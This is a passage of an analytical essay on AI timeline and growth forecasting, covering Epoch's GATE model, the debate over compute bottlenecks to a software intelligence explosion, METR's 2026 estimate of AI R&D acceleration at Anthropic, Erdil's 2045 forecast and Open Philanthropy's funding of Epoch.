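In March 2025, Epoch also released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), in which broad automation drives growth. According to Epoch's documentation, Erdil started the project and Barnett helped write it up and set its inputs. In GATE, as in the takeoff report, effective compute determines what AI can do.

GATE simulates a loop in which investment pays for chips and for research that improves chips and algorithms. Larger training runs then produce AI that can do more tasks, and the remaining computation runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. Their work raises economic output, and part of the additional output pays for more chips and research. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest at each point to give households the best stream of consumption over time.

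The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), bases its link between computation and automation largely on Davidson's work. It uses his gap in effective compute between the start of significant automation and full automation. Within that gap, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates an equal share of the tasks that people still did at the start. If the gap were 10,000-fold, that share would be a quarter.

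The important difference is in how research works. GATE uses this equation for software:

growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

S is the efficiency of algorithms and I is the money spent on improving them. The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ determines how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ determines how much additional spending helps. The equation has no term for research done by AI. The paper defends this as a simplification, since money can pay for human or AI researchers, and users can change λ to suit their views. But in GATE, better AI can speed up AI research only by making the economy richer, which leaves more money for research.

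That makes a software-only singularity practically impossible in the model. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew absurdly fast, such as by more than 1,000% a year. GATE cannot test Erdil and Barnett's claim that automated AI research matters less than broad automation, because it assumes away most of the effect in dispute.

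| | Takeoff report | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| What makes AI more capable | Effective compute | Effective compute |
| How automation spreads | Gradually, across a gap in effective compute | The same, with Davidson's gap |
| How AI speeds up AI research | It attracts investment and does research tasks itself | It raises output, which pays for more research |
| How investment grows | It surges once investors and governments "wake up" | A planner invests heavily in advance |
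| After full automation | AI far surpasses people in less than a year | Training stops |

GATE nevertheless predicts enormous changes. According to Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), the world may spend more than 10% of its output on computation, about 50 times the share at the time. Even with conservative inputs, the model predicts enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, it predicts economic growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year.

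With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected the remaining human tasks to slow growth more. The default ρ between tasks is −0.65, which makes the bottleneck tighter than the −0.5 in Davidson's model. They then added three obstacles: companies that capture only part of the value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers who cannot change jobs. Growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, which is comparable to the fastest growth in East Asia during the 20th century.

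Epoch does not offer these results as forecasts. Potlogea and Ho consider GATE's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The optimal AI investment for 2025 in the model is $25 trillion, and actual investment was nowhere near that. Epoch lists simplifications that could make GATE's growth estimates too low or too high. The model leaves out advances in technologies other than AI, which would make growth faster. It also assumes that AI without a body can replace human labor in every task, although many tasks would require robots. This assumption is hard to reconcile with Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on the physical side of research.

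In its answers to common questions about GATE, Epoch adds that the model is likely to predict poorly near and after full automation. In GATE, training a larger model is useful only because it increases the share of human tasks that AI can do, so the planner stops training once that share reaches 100%. In reality, a company might keep going to build AI that can do things no person can. Progress in Davidson's model is fastest in this same period, so GATE is least reliable where the two models differ most.

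### Greenblatt's review and Davidson's reply

Epoch asked outside researchers to review GATE and posted a severe review by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, on its own website. Greenblatt, who spent about three hours on the paper, thought it showed better than earlier models how revenue from AI pays for more chip factories. But he called its treatment of the most important questions "fatal" because it effectively ignored AI that works faster or better than people.

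Greenblatt also noted that GATE does not separate computation for research experiments from computation for training and running AI, although he believed experiments used more than either. When he ran the model's 95th-percentile scenario, it was much less aggressive than his own median forecast. This comparison is weaker evidence against GATE than his complaint about superhuman AI, because it depends on his forecast being right. Epoch concedes much of that complaint in its warning about full automation.

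By then Davidson had joined Forethought and was arguing for the possibility that Erdil and Barnett doubted. In March, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) had concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In April, Davidson answered Epoch's objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He called the objection one of the strongest to his view, then gave reasons to think that chips limit AI research less than machines limit a factory.

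The economic estimates may not apply to a software-only singularity, partly because they come from small changes. In a typical study, the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold. A software-only singularity would multiply the amount of thinking by many factors of ten, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers of the same kind, while AI researchers would become smarter and faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms gradually reorganize around whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thought fast AI researchers might reorganize this way in days or weeks.

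Davidson also questioned whether the supply of experiments is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability. He pointed to evidence against the possible objection that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of chips over the previous decade, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet progress had not slowed. This is his best argument, because it uses the history of AI instead of an analogy with manufacturing.

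Davidson has weaker support for his judgment that a limit below tenfold is implausible. He based it on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers about what unlimited expert labor could do, such as designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early.

A commenter on his note objected that the formula treats both inputs alike, so it also implies that today's researchers would progress only a few times faster with unlimited chips. Someone whose only computer was a man with an abacus could have used the same formula to argue that modern chips would make little difference. Yet computation for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, far more than the number of researchers, and progress had not hit any such limit.

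Davidson settled on a value of ρ between −0.2 and 0. Applying the formula with equal weights and fixed chips shows how much this changes:

| Amount of thought | Speed at ρ = −0.43 (Epoch's example) | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 32 | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity for AI directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula and got conflicting answers, so Davidson and Epoch can each still defend their figure.

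The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute for training could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He wrote that it was hard to know whether he disagreed with Epoch's conclusion at all, and even 40% is consistent with Epoch's "unlikely." They differ more on what to prepare for. Davidson and Houlden later modeled the process in detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), while Erdil and Barnett advised people to plan for AI taking over jobs gradually over several years or decades.

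Erdil and Barnett therefore disagree over method, which has some consequences for the work a funder should support. They thought it was more important to track AI's ordinary office skills than its performance on research tasks. But they also expected economic growth to accelerate, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more, so their argument was no reason for Open Philanthropy to stop treating AI as urgent.

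Epoch did not lose its funding over this either. The April 2025 grant is weak evidence, because it came within weeks of GATE's release and the funder's staff had probably begun considering the grant earlier. The much larger grant of October 2026 is better evidence, because by then the funder had had a year and a half to react.

### AI research in 2026

In 2025, Erdil and Barnett could say that coding tools had not noticeably accelerated research. That became harder to say in November 2026, when METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

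METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch developed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

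METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, close to the 1.8 that Davidson had predicted for AI that does 40% of research tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

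Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

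Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, had reached a similar figure by a different method in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that coding had taken up half of a researcher's time and that AI had not helped with the other half. With an elasticity of 1 between coding and other work, a researcher's output would rise by 8^0.5, or 2.8-fold. Because progress also depends on chips, he calculated that this would make research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast.

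Kwa listed reasons why the true figure might be lower. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or researchers may produce programs that barely help them. In an earlier METR experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion, so his estimate only weakly supports METR's later one.

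Kwa's calculation does count against one of Erdil and Barnett's arguments. They had suggested that research tasks depend on each other so strongly that automating some of them brings little benefit. If other work strictly limited coding, the amount of code could at most have doubled under his assumptions, but it rose eightfold. The calculation does not show how strongly chips limit research, and that bottleneck matters more to their case.

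Google DeepMind's experience was closer to what Erdil and Barnett would have predicted. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still required a person to guide or contribute to the work. An internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computation and organizational investment.

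The following month, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more of the credit, telling the *Financial Times* that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 releases (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He did not say that the process could run without people. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because the company based it on a measured trend, but it may have missed a change that was just beginning.

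Epoch AI has itself found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easier to train AI on them. Epoch cautions that other kinds of work may not have seen the same gains. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from a training method that suits certain tests rather than from AI doing research. METR's estimate has the same weakness because it also covers well-specified tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

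Some readers drew much stronger conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the bottleneck Epoch described will not appear at higher speeds, and a twofold speed-up is too small to test this. With fixed chips and equal weights, doubling the pace of progress takes about 5.4 times as much thought at Epoch's elasticity of 0.7, and 4 times as much at an elasticity of 1. Nobody can measure the amount of thought in a company precisely enough to distinguish these two cases.

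Anthropic's supply of chips is also growing. Kwa put the growth of computation at threefold a year, which eases the bottleneck but also makes it harder to detect. Epoch's example and Davidson's range differ clearly only at higher speeds of progress. A company that progressed ten times as fast without a matching increase in chips would refute Epoch's example, but the highest speedup METR said would not surprise it was about threefold.

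## A twenty-year timeline published by an Epoch researcher

Erdil and Barnett had argued that AI would transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), Erdil estimated a median of about 20 years, or until around 2045, for AI to fully automate remote work, meaning jobs that people can do from home. He gave a 30% chance of this happening within 10 years.

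Most people would consider a twenty-year timeline early, as Erdil pointed out, and the economist William Nordhaus thought AI might still be more than a century away. But most people working on AI expected it much sooner. Amodei had spoken of two or three years. Forecasts of one to ten years, such as the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, had become the default view, which anyone with a different forecast had to argue against.

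### From Nvidia's revenue to a date

People who expect AI soon usually extrapolate its recent progress, and Erdil asked which trend they meant. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can take over, and extrapolating labor's share of the US economy would give a timeline of a century or more. He chose Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to both AI developers and the large technology companies.

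He then estimated how much revenue would correspond to full automation. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024. Reaching $20 trillion would take a 200-fold increase, or between seven and eight doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take seven to eight years, which matches Erdil's figure for constant exponential growth.

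Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter. Extending that linear trend would delay automation by centuries, which he considered far too pessimistic. But he also had a precedent for a sharp slowdown. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Over the next 25 years, it doubled at most twice more, adjusted for inflation.

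Erdil's compromise was a growth rate that falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. (In linear growth, it falls by half.) He acknowledged that the exact figure affects the date, but wrote that any slowdown would still put full automation decades away. A simplified calculation casts doubt on that. If growth falls by a fraction s with each doubling, every doubling takes r = 1/(1 − s) times as long as the one before. When the first takes a year, n doublings take:

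T = (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1) years

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years for seven doublings | Years for eight doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 |
| 10% | 10 | 12 |
| 20% | 15 | 20 |
| 30% (Erdil's figure) | 26 | 38 |
| 50% (linear growth) | 127 | 255 |

A mild slowdown therefore adds only a few years, while Erdil's own figure gives a later date than his median. This may be because he also expected widespread automation to eventually pay for more chips and faster growth. The forecast depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure in advance.

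When Sharmake, a forum user, reposted the essay, one reader objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not how much work AI does for them. Another thought the trend had lasted because chip manufacturers were moving capacity from other customers to AI, and that this shift could not continue beyond about 2033.

The $20 trillion threshold also depends on AI costing about as much as the people it replaces. If AI did the same work for a tenth of their wages, full automation would require only $2 trillion in revenue, a little over four doublings from the 2024 level. Erdil argued that AI labor will be expensive at first, based on a comparison of chips with brains.

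### Comparing chips with brains

Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but Erdil estimated that they are only about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online and writing a report. He attributed this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that the tasks people find easy are the hardest for machines. Human brains evolved over a long time to do everyday tasks efficiently, but there was almost no time for them to evolve to do arithmetic efficiently. As AI takes over more everyday tasks, its advantage on each new one should shrink.

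In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a podcast episode that Epoch released in March 2025, Erdil and Barnett discussed how to recognize abilities that evolution has optimized, which should vary little between people. Chess ability varies widely. Improving chess programs from the level of a club player to that of a world champion took about 100,000 times as much computing, counting gains from better software. Most people can assemble flat-pack furniture, however, and Barnett suggested it as a benchmark for robots. Erdil illustrated what AI lacked with a Claude model playing *Pokémon*, which needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave even though it had been trained on many guides to the game.

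From this, Erdil concluded that AI would at first need at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaced. He assumed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a brain, or about 10²⁵ for everyone alive. If chips keep improving at the current rate, a dollar will buy 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years. He supposed that the world would then spend $10 trillion a year on computation, about 100 times what it spent on Nvidia's chips in 2024:

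3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar × 10¹³ dollars a year ÷ 3 × 10⁷ seconds a year = 10²⁶ FLOP per second

That is about ten times the capacity of all human brains. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data center chips could perform only 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, equivalent to four million brains.

Cotra had also used the brain to estimate computing power, but for training AI rather than running it, as Erdil did. Their methods therefore differ less than their forecast dates might suggest.

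His comparison may put the date too late. To automate remote work, AI would only have to match the brains of remote workers, who are a minority of the world's population. Chips may also accumulate faster than he assumed. Epoch estimated in *AI in 2030* that installed AI capacity grows 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, chips would match all human brains about nine years after the end of 2024 and reach ten times their capacity after about twelve, though buyers may not be able to finance such growth for that long.

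Erdil considered the objection that AI workers have advantages over people, because a company can train a model once, run many copies, and use them to replace its most productive staff first. He replied that AI already had these advantages in 2025 and was still earning only about $10,000 a year for each H100, a leading Nvidia chip. That is close to the world's economic output per person. The figure had not risen since ChatGPT's release, although models had improved enormously, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase before AI had automated the economy.

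### Colleagues who expected AI sooner

Erdil acknowledged in the essay that many others at Epoch had much shorter timelines. On the podcast a month earlier, he and Barnett had presented themselves as the two extremes within the organization, and Barnett said his forecasts in Epoch's internal exercises were usually the earliest or close to it. Barnett expected annual economic growth above 5%, sustained for a couple of years, in about 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected it in about 35.

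Erdil's forecast was also changing quickly. In *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo, his median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years. By the March podcast, it was about 30 years for any job people could do remotely. In the essay, published four weeks later, he gave 20 years and did not explain the change. As late as April 17, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025) had introduced him and Besiroglu as having timelines of 2045 or later.

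Barnett asked Erdil why, if new evidence always shortened his timelines, he did not shorten them all the way at once. Erdil replied that he had not changed his mind often enough to conclude that he was biased. He considered his update about revenue the most informative. In 2023, he had thought that leading AI companies might be earning $30 billion to $100 billion a year in about ten years. By March 2025, he expected that to happen in 2028 or 2029.

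### The forecast after eighteen months

Revenue grew faster than even the revised forecast predicted. Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue converted to an annual figure, was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's at $50 billion.

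In *An update on AI's most important number*, published in Epoch's own newsletter, You and Bye (2026) found that the two companies' combined run rate rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, and it was growing even faster in 2026. Erdil was not the only one who had expected growth to slow. Early in 2026, Epoch AI cautioned that growth this fast often slows and reported that both companies expected it to.

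These figures come from sales of AI services, so they also address part of the objection that Nvidia's revenue measures only inputs. If their revenue tripled every year, the two companies would go from $105 billion to Erdil's $20 trillion in less than five years. You and Bye made a similar calculation for the whole world economy and got about six years, but they called the calculation very naive.

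Nvidia's revenue has also grown faster than the linear trend. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Its annualized revenue therefore rose by an average of $59 billion a quarter, nearly three times the pace Erdil had described. If it doubled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, the early end of the range Erdil calculated for growth that never slows.

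His claim about revenue per chip has probably failed too. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew 16-fold between the start of 2025 and August 2026. If AI capacity grew 2.3-fold a year, it roughly quadrupled over the same period, so revenue per unit of capacity also grew about fourfold. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share, but that difference is unlikely to explain a fourfold increase.

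Signs of the slowdown Erdil predicted have appeared only recently. You and Bye noted that the two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. Adding Anthropic's October figure to OpenAI's gives $131 billion, a quarter more than in August. If that increase took three months, revenue was growing about 2.4-fold a year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, reported that Anthropic warned in its filing of a possible sharp slowdown, although its revenue had just surged in a single month.

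You and Bye offered an explanation that would fit Erdil's view. Coding agents may have become useful enough in late 2025 to pass a threshold, as chatbots did with ChatGPT, and sales may slow once most programmers have them. Whether growth picks up again depends on how many such thresholds remain. Erdil had written that he would be surprised if the industry's revenue doubled every year for eight years, and it has done so for less than two.

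AI's abilities in late 2026 are harder to judge. After the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo, who does not write code, proposed a test to Erdil based on when AI could replace hired engineers in implementing most of Kokotajlo's ideas for machine learning experiments. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, while Erdil thought it probably would not happen within 15.

Kokotajlo looks likely to be right. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing very large software engineering jobs when a computer can easily check the result. The post raises its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Kokotajlo has also moved his forecast for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to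 write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

But Erdil already expected AI to do well at writing software that a computer can check. His doubts were about messy jobs that involve long plans and changing circumstances. Redwood's estimate also still implies a more than 70% chance that AI will not have taken over AI research by 2029. Erdil's 2045 median has not been ruled out so far, but his main argument for it was revenue, which has grown much as people with shorter timelines would have predicted.

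### How far the essay contradicts the funder

In 2022, Cotra's median for transformative AI was about 2040. In 2023, Davidson's model gave 2043 for AI able to do every cognitive task, a milestone close to Erdil's. Erdil's date of around 2045 hardly contradicts either forecast.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | August 2022 | Transformative AI | about 2040 |
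| Davidson | January 2023 | AI able to do every cognitive task | 2043 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| Cotra | November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2036 |
| Erdil | November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2063 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | about 2045 |

The probabilities for the next decade are even closer. Cotra gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, and Erdil gave full automation of remote work a 30% chance by 2035. Karnofsky's 2016 argument for ranking AI risk so high required only that the probability of transformative AI by 2036 be above 10%. By that standard, Erdil's forecast supported the funder's spending.

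The gap is larger when the forecasts are for the same milestone. In *AI Timelines*, Erdil's median was 27 years later than Cotra's. Cotra later commented that her timelines had become much shorter, mainly because AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. Her new estimate was close to that of a researcher who placed himself halfway between her earlier 13 years and Kokotajlo's 4. On the geometric scale he used, halfway is about 7 years, or the early 2030s. Erdil's 2045 was therefore more than a decade later than the estimate that Cotra, the funder's best-known forecaster, held by then, although the funder had not published her new estimate in a report.

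Erdil and Cotra also differed over economic growth. Cotra's 2020 definition of transformative AI required growth ten times as fast as today's. In the March podcast, Erdil did not expect even 5% growth until about 2060. His forecast for remote work was still 30 years then, so he might have chosen an earlier date for growth by late April.

Erdil disagreed most sharply with *AI 2027* and the forecasts of people such as Amodei, which relied on a rapid acceleration once AI could automate AI research. He doubted this acceleration because of bottlenecks in chips and data. He gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

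Sharmake argued that if Erdil's essay was right, slow approaches to AI safety, including mathematical research that must be done step by step and efforts to enhance human intelligence, would have time to succeed. That might change how Open Philanthropy divided its money among AI safety projects, but it was no reason to spend less on them.

### The departure to Mechanize

Before the essay appeared, Erdil had announced that he was leaving Epoch. He, Barnett and Besiroglu had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. It planned to build simulated workplaces where AI could practice the skills Erdil found lacking, such as carrying out long plans reliably. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported on April 23 that Barnett had already left and that the other two would stay about another month. Mechanize used the same kind of calculation as Erdil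 to advertise its potential market, adding up the world's wages to get $60 trillion a year.

Erdil was still on Epoch's staff when it published the essay, but he would soon no longer need its grants, so he risked little by contradicting the funder. Epoch risked more, but it could point out that he was speaking for himself. Its newsletter now carries a notice, above You and Bye's article, that posts represent only their authors' views.

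Mechanize attracted far more anger than the timeline did. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, called Besiroglu a traitor. Dyos also quoted a critic who thought the news nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been helping companies build more powerful AI.

Critics on forums focused on Epoch's funding. Open Philanthropy had supported Epoch as part of its work on AI risk, and three of the people it had funded were now trying to speed AI up. One commenter asked whether Epoch should return unspent donations if its outlook had changed since it received them. In February 2023, Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025, so its views could have changed before the money was spent. Others replied that Epoch had never promised to oppose faster AI, that Barnett in particular had been open about his opinions, and that funders who cared about what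 Epoch's staff believed could have asked.

Sevilla, Epoch's director, joined the discussion and said he was staying. He wrote that he had started Epoch partly to gather evidence about AI risk and had become more skeptical of that risk as he learned more. On balance, he supported faster AI development. He worried less about a violent takeover by AI than about concentrated power and people gradually losing influence. He stressed that these were his personal views and that his staff's views varied. Epoch AI states that, as an organization, it is neutral on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that many of its projects may help advance AI.

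Sevilla's remarks contradicted the funder more seriously than Erdil's forecast of 2045 did. Sevilla, the grantee's director, doubted the risk and wanted faster progress, which disputes the purpose of the funding. The case for AI safety work would still hold if Erdil's date were correct.

The grants that followed are some evidence of how Open Philanthropy reacted to this, though the one from April 2025 is again weak evidence because the funder may have decided on it before anyone had heard of Mechanize. For the next 18 months, Epoch's only grants from the funder were for a data center tracker and a compute budget, whereas it had previously received general support about once a year. The longer gap might reflect hesitation, but the April grant was also the largest until then and may have lasted longer.

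Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant is better evidence of tolerance than the grants that followed Epoch's corrections to the funder's growth rates. It came long after the departures and Sevilla's remarks, so Epoch had not lost the funder's support over either.

It is not evidence that the funder would keep paying for Erdil's views. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu had left Epoch over a year earlier, and the funder may have been more comfortable with Epoch without them. Erdil had also been the most conservative forecaster there. Many of his remaining colleagues expected AI much sooner than he did, which put them closer to Cotra's revised forecast.

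## Reviews that doubted the funder's forecasts of explosive growth

The date Cotra forecast in 2020 for transformative AI is wrong if AI cannot make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does today, however well she estimated the computation required. Her colleagues Roodman and Davidson studied whether such growth is possible, drawing much of their evidence from ancient history. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that evidence in 2020. Three years later, two Epoch researchers reviewed the objections to very fast growth and judged it more likely than Davidson had.

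### Ten thousand years of acceleration

The world economy now doubles every 20 to 30 years. Ten thousand years ago, doubling took about 3,000 years, according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). His full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), adds that annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within a few decades.

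Some economists explain the acceleration by a feedback loop in which ideas, such as better ways to farm, help feed more people, who then have more ideas. Ideas matter so much because everyone can use the same one at once, which isn't true of a plow.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) describes an example economy that starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles labor, capital and skills, which doubles output. It also doubles technology, which doubles output again, to four units. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36.

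The loop broke around 1880, when people in rich countries began having fewer children as they became wealthier. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. Davidson argued that AI could restore the loop, because new ideas would bring in money for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

### Roodman's model

Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The earliest figure is $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, or four million people living on $400 a year each. Without its random element, the model is:

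g = s × y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is above 0, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output becomes infinite on a definite date. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, which means each doubling takes 0.68 times as long as the one before. If the first takes nine years, the next takes about six and the one after that about four. Infinitely many doublings then fit into:

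9 / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 28 years

Counting from 2019, that leads to 2047, Roodman's median date for infinite output. His 95% range was 16 years either way.

Roodman had hoped that adding random shocks, such as plagues and wars, would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable in his model, but the chance of avoiding it came out at 1 in 10⁶⁹. He did not believe this literally, since inventions take time to spread and resources run out. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concluded that the economy's long-run path is unstable and that another explosion in growth could come, most plausibly through AI.

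He also recalled a warning from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has since halved, and the date has passed.

Roodman found a weakness in the model through his own tests. Using only data up to 1700, he simulated the years to 1820 many times, and actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. In the same test, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. He took these three results as a strong sign that 19th-century growth had departed from the earlier pattern. Output since 1990 has been lower than the model predicted.

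### Davidson's report

Davidson concluded that economics gives no strong reason to dismiss Cotra's forecast. He defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, enough to double the economy in under three years. He offered two arguments besides the feedback loop. First, growth has sped up before for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be rash to rule out another increase. Second, standard models of growth since 1900 often predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers, regardless of how the economy grew in prehistory.

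Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more. He multiplied a chance of over 30% that capable enough AI is developed in time by a chance of over one in three that it then causes such growth. The 10% is a lower bound, and his own estimate, given in an appendix, is about 30%. He also saw at least a 25% chance that growth would slow until the economy doubled only about every 50 years.

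Roodman's model implied growth of about 7% in 2020, more than twice the actual rate before the pandemic. Davidson built a version that starts from actual growth instead. Its median for the first year of explosive growth was 2082, compared with 2043 in Roodman's. Its 80% interval ran from 2035 to 2870, so it does little to narrow down the date.

Economists were far more skeptical. In a survey Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. He pointed out that the survey showed them only 20th-century growth rates and did not mention AI. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, called it thought-provoking and balanced.

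### Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient data

Garfinkel wrote nearly all of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) before Roodman's study appeared, and he strongly recommended that study to readers. He questioned an older claim, from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the beginning of farming. Under that claim, B would be 1 in the formula above.

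Much of the evidence for this was close to guesswork. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC were all based on one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Even if the figures were accurate, they did not clearly show that growth was accelerating. Using data up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that B lay between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, which would mean steady growth. B was clearly above zero only when he added data from about 1750 onward. Giving longer periods more weight changed this result, but mainly because of a single figure, the one for 10,000 to 5000 BC.

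He also showed why a good fit to the whole of history proves little. The same calculation would give a B above zero even if growth had been zero until 1700 and a steady 2% since. A B above zero therefore shows only that growth is faster now than it used to be, which nobody disputes.

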